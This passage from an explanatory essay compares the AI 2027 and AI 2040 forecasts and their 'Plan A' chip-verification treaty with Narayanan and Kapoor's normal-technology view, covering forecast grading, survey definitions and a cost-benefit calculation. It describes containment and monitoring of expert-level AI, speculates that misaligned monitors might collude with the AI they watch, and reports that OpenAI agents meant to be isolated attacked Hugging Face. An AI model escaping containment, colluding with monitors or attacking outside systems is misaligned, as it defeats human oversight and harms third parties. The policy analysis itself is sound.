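The design of the controls matters as well as their strength. Buterin notes that under the plan, any one of two to five powers could stop advanced computing everywhere, including its own. He prefers this to a system that would let those powers cut off people they disliked but exempt themselves. A government that would lose its own AI by switching off its enemies' has less reason to abuse the switch, though it could still threaten to use it if its economy depended less on AI than theirs.

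Another critic argued that any plan for controlling AI while dispersing power could be changed slightly to leave power with the people in charge, and would work just as well. Governments able to agree on Plan A could also agree on a version that suits them better. The authors reply that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of several governments, some of them democracies, would be much less dangerous than one global dictator. This is right if the alternative is a fast race that somebody wins. It is less persuasive if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, because then nobody was about to win such a race, and the treaty would concentrate power that competition might have kept dispersed.

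Even if the treaty worked as intended, it would spread power between countries more reliably than within them. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises the plan for ignoring the possibility that AI will strengthen the Communist Party's hold on China. American inspectors could confirm that a Chinese data centre was not training a forbidden model, but they would have no authority to stop the police from using a permitted model to find dissidents.

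## How the forecasts have fared

People on both sides made predictions about 2025 and 2026, and we can compare some of them with what happened. Nobody can yet check arguments about who will control AI in the 2030s.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write *AI 2027*, graded the scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They compared how far each measure had moved with how far it was predicted to move in the scenario. The overall score was about 65%, where 100% means exactly on schedule.

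| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The worst miss in the table is on SWE-bench, where *AI 2027* predicted a gain of 13 points and the best model gained 2.5. Time horizons are harder to score because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace of a trajectory that matched the scenario.

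The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so a simple average of all 15 gives 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, because they think capabilities matter more than computing power, and got a lower figure of 58–66%.

If AI progress continues at 65% of the speed *AI 2027* predicted, the takeoff it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Slower growth in chips and staff would move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These estimates assume that events are following the scenario at a slower pace. The scenario's early predictions also fit the normal-technology view, so their accuracy is weak evidence for the later takeoff.

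### Should the research speed-up count most?

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, objected that the 65% came mainly from things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. He thought the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, and on that measure the authors had given themselves only 17%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was easy to misread. The AI Futures Project explained that they had set their starting estimate for early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. To use invented numbers, if they expected the speed-up to rise from 1.3 to 1.6 and now believe it rose from 1.05 to 1.35, it has risen by the full 0.3 they expected, but it is only 0.05 above the old starting point, or 17% of the expected rise. On this reading, AI research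 is about eight months behind schedule rather than advancing at a sixth of the predicted speed.

Newman added corrections to his article, but he was right that the speed-up in coding is the measure that matters. The AI Futures Project gave it more weight than time horizons or revenue when predicting the arrival of the automated coder in the update it published after *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

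These inputs are still uncertain. A later METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would make the wait 44 months, or more than seven years if the gain also doubled only every ten months. The evidence for fast doubling comes largely from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, which aren't strictly comparable because the first covered only some of the heaviest users of its coding agent.

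The same update regraded *AI 2027* at 70–90% of the predicted pace. It is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects faster progress, because the graders also dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly, and some compute predictions, which had gone well. Kokotajlo moved his forecast by only one month in response to the new grade.

The scenario's largest numerical error was its forecast of public concern about AI, which hardly rose in the survey chosen to measure it. The chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was also wrong. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but the graders found no sign of this. The scenario was more accurate about Chinese models, which it placed about six months behind American ones. The actual gap was about seven months.

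At the pace of *AI 2027*, AI would complete tasks that take people about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR's figure for Mythos Preview in May was just over three hours. To reach 120 by December, that task length would have to double about every six weeks, but recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Revenue, however, is ahead of the scenario if press reports are right. The scenario gave its leading company $55 billion a year in 2026, and OpenAI was reported to be making nearly $70 billion a year by September.

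Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a similar forecast, predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), written by an outsider, rates three of the forecast's major predictions as on track and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. It rates the other four as unresolved or too early to grade.

### The slow side's record

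Narayanan and Kapoor have made far fewer predictions that can be graded. Those on persuasion and forecasting are testable, but most of their claims have no date. They subtitled a June 2024 essay "Scaling will run out. The question is when." In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, which gives the subtitle some support. But AI kept improving quickly, partly through reasoning models, so the subtitle would have been wrong as a forecast of slow progress.

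In April 2025, Narayanan said what would change his mind and by when. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines, asked him to imagine that 2025 or 2026 brought a fairly general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights, and that worked well enough for him to want it. He answered that this "would definitely be a big shift". He said the obstacles were unreliability, cost, difficulty with context and attacks that hide instructions in what the assistant reads. If developers overcame them within a year or two, "even for one application", he would significantly change his assessment.

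So far the condition looks unmet. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that the assistants of 2025 struggled to attract users, and in July 2026 Narayanan still thought no agent could be general, work unsupervised and handle serious tasks safely all at once. Coding is a possible exception, because coding agents went from novelty to daily use in about the time he allowed. He can say that programmers still supervise them, but his own phrase was "even for one application", so coding alone could meet the condition.

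Cotra also asked how he would react to records from inside AI companies showing that staff were rapidly deferring to AI on broad decisions, including large purchases. He called that really strong evidence. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic found that AI was mostly assisting people, with signs that autonomous work was coming. That is closer to what Cotra described than any evidence available in 2025.

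Sceptics of deep learning have done worse when they predicted an early halt to progress. Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. His complaint that such systems are unreliable has held up better than the claim in his title. That June he offered to bet that AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks by the end of 2029. One was to turn any written mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, and OpenAI's Lean proofs suggest that this is getting close. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which AI still looks unlikely to do by then.

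Opinions have also changed quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, according to Wiblin, he called them "alien tools".

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical post, predicts that at the end of 2027 AI will still not produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The mathematical results of 2026 already put that in doubt. Someone from the *AI 2027* team replied under the post that the team also expected its milestones to come after 2027, so an uneventful 2027 would not be evidence for one view over the other.

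Experts with no stake in either camp have tended to underestimate how quickly AI's test scores would rise. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and AI experts an 8.6% chance. Late in 2025 the institute asked a panel of experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. Their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts' forecasts were still too low,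 but by less than the percentages suggest.

### What the surveys ask

A forecast date for "AGI" is hard to interpret without the exact question the forecasters answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the institute's panel made in April and May 2026, using an elaborate definition. The system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, rather than when it will exist.

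The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, an even chance of happening by 2050. People often quote 2050 without the condition. Together, the two estimates imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts also put three quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, which suggests that the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

Metaculus has two well-known forecasting questions. One is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a Turing test (by convincing judges in conversation that it is human), do well on language and school mathematics tests, and learn an old video game from limited play. The other is about a system that can pass a harder Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs, and assemble a model car with robotic hands.

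AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. It told both groups to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

| Question | Median |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (July 2026) | August 2028 |
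| Metaculus, general AI (July 2026) | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task (2023) | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI (2026) | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation (2023) | 2116 |

The two AI Impacts answers, one about tasks and the other about occupations, are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Perhaps people think of nurses and judges when asked about occupations, and of tests when asked about tasks. Whatever the reason, researchers whose answers shift by seven decades when the wording changes don't hold a firm view about the date.

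Forecasts also depend on who is asked. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, recruited 421 people for a survey about 2025, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half the respondents expected machines that meet nearly the same definition as AI Impacts' "every task" by 2030, 17 years before the AI researchers' median. Three quarters of all respondents saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, so people already worried about AI were probably overrepresented.

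The AI Futures Project recently made its own forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to refute, because supporters could blame a missed date on regulation or on the pauses that companies announced in 2026.

Forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. AI Impacts' median date for "every task" moved from 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2047 in its 2023 survey. The AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo's forecasts had moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The institute's experts now expect AI to have a greater effect than they expected in mid-2025. They think the most likely outcome by 2040, with a 35% chance, is a technology on the scale of electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor use. They give another 35% chance to something bigger, on the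 scale of agriculture or the rise of humans.

### From test scores to power and growth

The AI Digest survey shows that a good record of forecasting benchmarks may prove little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
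| Cybench, a set of hacking problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but poor at predicting what AI would do outside the laboratory, where some of their forecasts were too high and others too low. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as people who expected them later. The two groups can expect similar scores and still disagree about dates. Some people expect human-level machines later because they think a high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, is little evidence of how well AI would do research in a company with millions of lines of code.

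Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that does half of them. Two forecasters might both expect the first in 2031 but disagree about whether the gap will last two years or thirty. Benchmark results until 2031 will support both forecasts equally. Benchmark results also can't distinguish between forecasts of growth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra discussed a 1,000-fold disagreement about how much AI will affect growth, and traced much of the dispute to whether AGI would speed up science, construction and manufacturing. Forecasts about power need still more assumptions that benchmarks don't test, such as whether governments would act and whether rivals would keep up.

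Revenue is the best partial answer to this objection, because customers pay for usefulness, not scores. Even a group that mostly expected AI to transform the world within 15 years predicted only about half of the companies' actual revenue. This is evidence against the view that the scores are meaningless, though it doesn't show that AI will soon run the economy.

### Are such probabilities worth anything?

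In July 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. There are three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count past accidents, but there are no past cases of superintelligence. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but we have no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they think putting a number on it makes speculation look like measurement.

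Checking such judgements is also very difficult. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, their penalties are 0.0001 and 0.01. A good forecaster may answer thousands of other questions, so that difference would barely affect their overall score, yet a government might act very differently on a 10% risk than on a 1% risk.

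Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters and is the institute's chief scientist, wants precise predictions to replace overconfident proclamations. "Unlikely" and "decades away" are forecasts too, and leaving out the number makes them harder to check. The institute therefore asks many questions that will soon have answers, hoping to learn which panellists are most accurate and what those panellists believe about the other questions. This is a good reply to people who prefer not to make precise forecasts. It doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because nobody knows whether skill at predicting next year's scores carries over to an unprecedented event, and the AI Digest results give little reason to assume it does.

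A more elaborate calculation may not help either. A reader in the discussion under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted Alexander's review of an earlier forecast by Cotra. She had predicted spending and the price of computation well, but had assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Cotra had said she was least sure of this rate. Over ten years, algorithms become 14 times as good at 30% a year and 59,000 times as good at 200%. The mistake made her dates too late, so distrust of such models is not in itself a reason to expect slow progress.

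In his exchange with Cotra, Narayanan proposes testing whole worldviews. Each side would say in advance what it expects across a range of indicators, and people would then judge which worldview fits better. That would suit a claim like his, that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because no single yes-or-no question captures it, but the result would depend heavily on the judges. Kokotajlo and Lifland have at least published a spreadsheet that their critics can dispute, while Narayanan and Kapoor have yet to publish an equivalent for the normal-technology view.

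## What each view recommends, and the cost of being wrong

Governments have to act before anyone knows which forecast is right. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to jointly hold AI back for about a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to leave the development of AI largely alone and make society better at coping with its effects. Either programme could do serious harm if its supporters were wrong about the technology.

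### How Plan A would work

In the scenario in *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the American government concludes in the late 2020s that the AI race is out of control and proposes joint regulation to China. The two countries ban large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. By 2030 they can check on each other well enough to let the research resume.

The checks depend on tracking AI chips. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them, so inspectors could follow each new chip to a licensed data centre, according to Astral Codex Ten. They would trace older chips through sales records, and most of those chips are in data centres too large to hide. By the plan's estimate, inspectors would find about 98.5% of existing chips. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author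 returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Companies would still train and sell AI, but under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop rising at AI that outperforms top human experts, and vast numbers of these systems would start working on alignment. Plan A doesn't assume they are trustworthy, so AI from other companies and countries would monitor them, data connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices.

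If alignment were not solved, the pause could continue indefinitely. In the scenario, the pause succeeds, and around 2040 governments give AI the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while people still make everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. In his introduction to the plan, Scott Alexander admits that this last step comes so quickly partly for the story's sake, and says that AI development should take until 2100 if necessary.

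A long pause is itself dangerous, because countries would keep accumulating chips. Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal collapsed, countries might restart the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as they had when they signed it. Plan A would therefore let the United States and China switch off or destroy each other's new chips. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's without killing anyone or starting a world war.

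Alexander's main reason for not waiting longer is that such agreements don't last. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university might eventually be able to train a dangerous model on hardware too small for inspectors to notice.

Some critics would rather shut AI research down completely and dismantle the chip factories. One of Plan A's defenders thought this might be just as good, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips might give its owner a decisive advantage in a world that had given up AI, when it would give little advantage in a world full of expert-level AI.

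### The authors' own odds

The authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and they think such a deal would have about a 50% chance of dissolving or becoming much weaker before 2040. Together, these estimates imply a 2.5–10% chance that governments sign such a deal and keep it largely intact until 2040.

Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A went ahead. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and defends the plan only because he thinks the alternatives are worse. If there is a race to build AI, he expects people to lose control of it more often than not.

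The authors estimate that cheating is a smaller part of the danger, with around a 10% chance that a secret project reaches top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040. Such a project would need over ten years to do what the leading companies could have done in about one, because it would have very few chips. In the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while legal AI research at the start of 2029 uses about 100 million, or 200 times as many.

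Published research would still help anyone who cheats by running a secret project. The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* says that algorithms spread to such projects but chips don't, so the plan tries to get most of its progress from adding chips. This makes sense as long as nobody discovers a method that needs far fewer chips. The plan treats such a discovery as unlikely because people have long looked for more brain-like designs without success.

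Robots may be harder to monitor than data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) describes workable ways to verify some AI agreements but predicts severe political difficulties in regulating mobile devices in detail in sensitive areas such as weapons. Plan A also caps robots, at 80 million for the United States in 2032. One reviewer who mostly supports the plan expects the cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead over the United States, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had.

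The two governments would also disagree about what the rules mean. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* takes an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job, which could be very valuable or very dangerous. The critic complains that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute short of the two countries destroying each other's chips. Kokotajlo imagines something closer to the wartime alliance between the Americans and the Soviets than to a treaty, with hundreds of officials constantly in touch (Rodriguez and Cox). That would help with misunderstandings, but the wartime allies were fighting a common enemy, and the United States and China would cooperate this closely only if both were convinced that AI was a common enemy too.

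### Could AI stay at the level of experts for years?

Mitchell Porter argues that Plan A is impossible even if both governments keep their word. He doesn't believe that millions of systems as capable as the best human experts could work for years without producing superintelligence. He says that a million digital copies of John von Neumann would not stay within anyone's political order.

A co-author of the plan questioned in reply who would build the superintelligence, since legal research would be public and regulated, and illegal research would be short of chips. Anyone who tried to use the legal expert-level AI for secret research would also have to evade the systems that monitor its use.

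This deals with the people who might build superintelligence, but Porter's worry was about the AI. Plan A relies on containment to address that worry, and the record of containment so far is poor. OpenAI's agents, for example, were supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Plan A's data centres would have far better security, and their owners would have less reason to hurry, but the data centres would also hold far more capable AI for at least five years. If the monitoring systems were misaligned too, they might cooperate with the AI they were watching. Using monitors trained by different companies would make that less likely, but nobody has tested this on AI that capable.

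### A forecast, a recommendation or both

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Richard Ngo thinks it is an optimistic forecast, which makes it hard to tell what the project wants from what it expects. In the plan, AI alignment becomes a science in 2038, and people hand over control in 2040. Ngo would want a much slower handover, because ordinary people couldn't understand and agree to such a change in two years. He can't tell whether the project prefers this speed or thinks nothing slower is politically possible.

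He also doubts that anyone wants the "five centuries in five years" of progress that the scenario describes. He argues that presenting this as the cautious option may make truly slow progress look unrealistic. He advised the authors to remove every date after the deal begins.

Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts of the scenario from the realistic ones. The supplement is enough for a careful reader, but it won't help the many people who know only the title and could easily mistake it for a new forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

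Ngo's other complaint is that Plan A treats a race with China as natural. He expects AI to cause so much trouble inside both countries that their leaders will become cautious anyway. Republicans fear that technology companies will censor them, Democrats fear the power of the companies' owners, and the Chinese Communist Party fears losing control of its population. He notes that even during the Cold War, Americans put much of their energy into domestic conflicts. He worries that people who care about safety make a race more likely by planning for one.

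Kokotajlo has since moved towards this position. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Ngo accepts that the world may eventually need a treaty with strict verification, and thinks it would be stronger if it grew out of domestic laws. They still disagree about how much time there is to do things in that order.

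### The programme of resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They defended this recommendation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) against Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI may justify stopping companies from selling some products.

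They call a government's intervention more extraordinary the more it has of these features:

- It restricts people because of harm that has not happened yet.
- It restricts people who would not be responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making laws, for example through emergency powers.

Plan A has the first two. It could avoid the third if legislatures approved it.

Their historical example is encryption, which hides messages from everyone but the intended reader. The American government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the historical evidence is mixed, since Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using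 dynamite. Encryption also shows only that governments can overestimate the danger of a tool, so it is a poor guide to AI that might act against its owners.

In computer security, resilience would mean paying experts to find flaws and giving schools, hospitals and power companies AI tools to test their own systems. Governments could defend against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would work whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect open-weight models to match any dangerous new capability within months, so they think restrictions can at best allow a little time to strengthen these defences.

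The rest of the programme, set out in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, aims to reduce uncertainty and spread the benefits of AI. Governments would, for instance, fund research into how criminals actually use AI and support projects in which researchers with opposing views work together. They would have several regulators instead of one, and encourage competition, including from open-weight models. Well-designed rules can also speed up adoption, as when Americans registered many more small drones after the aviation regulator set clear rules for them in 2016.

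Resilience depends on governments doing ordinary work well, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American federal government is bad at this. Legislators would have to fund the defenses, and many agencies would have to cooperate. A fair comparison is between the resilience governments would actually build and the restrictions they would enforce, and both may fall well short of the plans. Resilience would also protect less well against superintelligence than against criminals, because the AI could look for weaknesses the defenders had missed.

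### Why the two programmes can't simply be averaged

Narayanan and Kapoor think the kind of compromise politicians often seek when experts disagree is unlikely to work here, because some measures that reduce one danger increase the other. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also give those companies more power over everyone else. Open-weight models weaken monopolies, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

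A half-measure can have the drawbacks of both approaches. If the United States banned open-weight models but other countries didn't, American universities and small firms could no longer publish their own models, while criminals could still download foreign ones. The ban would do much of the harm that Narayanan and Kapoor fear without providing much of the safety that the forecasters want.

Some compromises do work. For example, a company could give hospitals and software makers a new model a few months before everyone else, so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and they rank voluntary testing among the milder interventions. Their argument is strongest against partial bans, which do little if people can get around them.

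### Working out the decision

A simple inequality shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the chance of superintelligence on the default path and D the harm it would then be expected to do. Let e be the share of that harm that a restriction would prevent, and c the cost of the restriction if it proved needless. The restriction is worthwhile if

p·e·D > (1 − p)·c

Suppose D is 100, e is 0.3 (the restriction would prevent 30% of the harm), and c is 5. If p is 30%, the expected benefit is 9 and the expected cost is 3.5, so the restriction is worthwhile. If p is 10%, the benefit is 3 and the cost is 4.5, so it isn't. The expected benefit and cost are equal when p = c/(e·D + c), or about 14%. These numbers are only illustrations, and the answer depends heavily on e and c.

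| Restriction (D = 100) | e | c | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30% | 5 | 14% |
| Cheap if needless | 30% | 1 | 3% |
| Expensive if needless | 30% | 30 | 50% |
| Prevents little | 5% | 5 | 50% |
| Prevents little and is expensive if needless | 5% | 30 | 86% |

Kokotajlo's figures imply a large e. If the risk of catastrophe is at least 50% in a race and 15% under Plan A, the plan prevents at least 70% of it. With c at 5, Plan A would then be worthwhile if p were above about 7%. Apart from what is lost in trying to get a deal, his low odds that governments will agree to the plan don't change this threshold, because a 10% chance of a deal makes both the expected benefit and the expected loss from a needless deal ten times smaller.

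The forecasters think c is small. They expect the economy to grow faster under Plan A than it ever has, so people would still get cures and cheap goods, only a few years later. If AI progressed slowly, it might not reach the ceiling on capability for decades. Alexander says that in this case he is wrong about everything and none of it really matters.

But much of the harm wouldn't depend on the ceiling, because governments would still control the chip supply, inspect data centres and ban new open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions like these would increase monopoly and could permanently expand the state's power over what people may build and publish. They also argue that a democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they doubt that anyone can quantify the harm of breaking that principle.

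They also object to the calculation itself. They consider p unknowable for the same reasons they reject estimates of the chance of human extinction. D is open to dispute too, because someone who counts all the people who might ever live could set it at 10,000 instead of 100. The starting example's threshold would then fall from 14% to less than 0.2%, and almost any restriction would seem justified. And e could be negative, in which case the restriction does harm whatever the value of p. Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting access to AI might make catastrophes more likely, because everyone would depend on a few models with the same flaws. A treaty that collapsed after years of building chips might also leave the world worse off, which is why Plan A calls for the ability to destroy the chips.

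Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions are wrong. They favor this approach over estimating probabilities. It is sensible where such policies exist, but a government that refuses a restriction is still taking a risk. In the starting example, refusing is right only if p is below 14%, whether or not anyone has estimated p. The best reply to this objection is that e and c are so uncertain that nobody knows the threshold either.

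Governments may be able to wait for better evidence. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that they should focus on keeping their options open, because transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and nobody knows what it will be like. In the starting example with p at 10%, a restriction today would do more harm than good. If the government could first find out whether superintelligence was coming, it would restrict AI only when necessary. It would keep the expected benefit of 3 without the harm of a needless restriction, so being able to wait and then act would be worth up to 3.

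Real evidence would be less clear, and waiting for it is safe only if it arrives in time. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months, while Plan A's monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. A government that wanted to keep this option open would have to start building the equipment well before it was sure of needing it. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI stops behaving like a normal technology.

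### What both sides support, and what governments have done

Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies for resilience into four groups, and they hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on three of them. Only the fourth, which includes open-weight models and competition between regulators, might make a superintelligence harder to control. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo recommends protecting whistleblowers and building expertise in government, which he lists among smaller steps towards Plan A. He would also make AI companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. That would slow self-improvement and might speed up diffusion, but Narayanan and Kapoor probably wouldn't support a limit on research.

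The measures that both camps support have made uneven progress.

| Measure | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publication of safety plans | California requires it of the largest developers, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Reports of serious incidents | Required in the European Union and California, with gaps |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California protects some employees of leading developers |
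| Independent audits | Companies have mostly let auditors in voluntarily, as Anthropic did with METR |
| Legal protection for outside safety researchers | No concrete federal action in the United States as of May 2026 |
| Technical expertise in government | Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models |

In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or protection for researchers. The two camps agree on these measures, so disagreement about superintelligence can't explain the delay.

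Existing rules may also miss the most important incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the European duty to report has important limits, and that American state laws may be poorly suited to events like the attack on Hugging Face. It urges regulators to interpret the European law broadly so that such incidents are reported. Two other incidents, involving the software library RubyGems in May 2026 and an Australian government health portal in June, came to light only later. Prompt reports would help the defenders whom Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen, and give governments some of the evidence they need to judge whether a restriction like Plan A is necessary.
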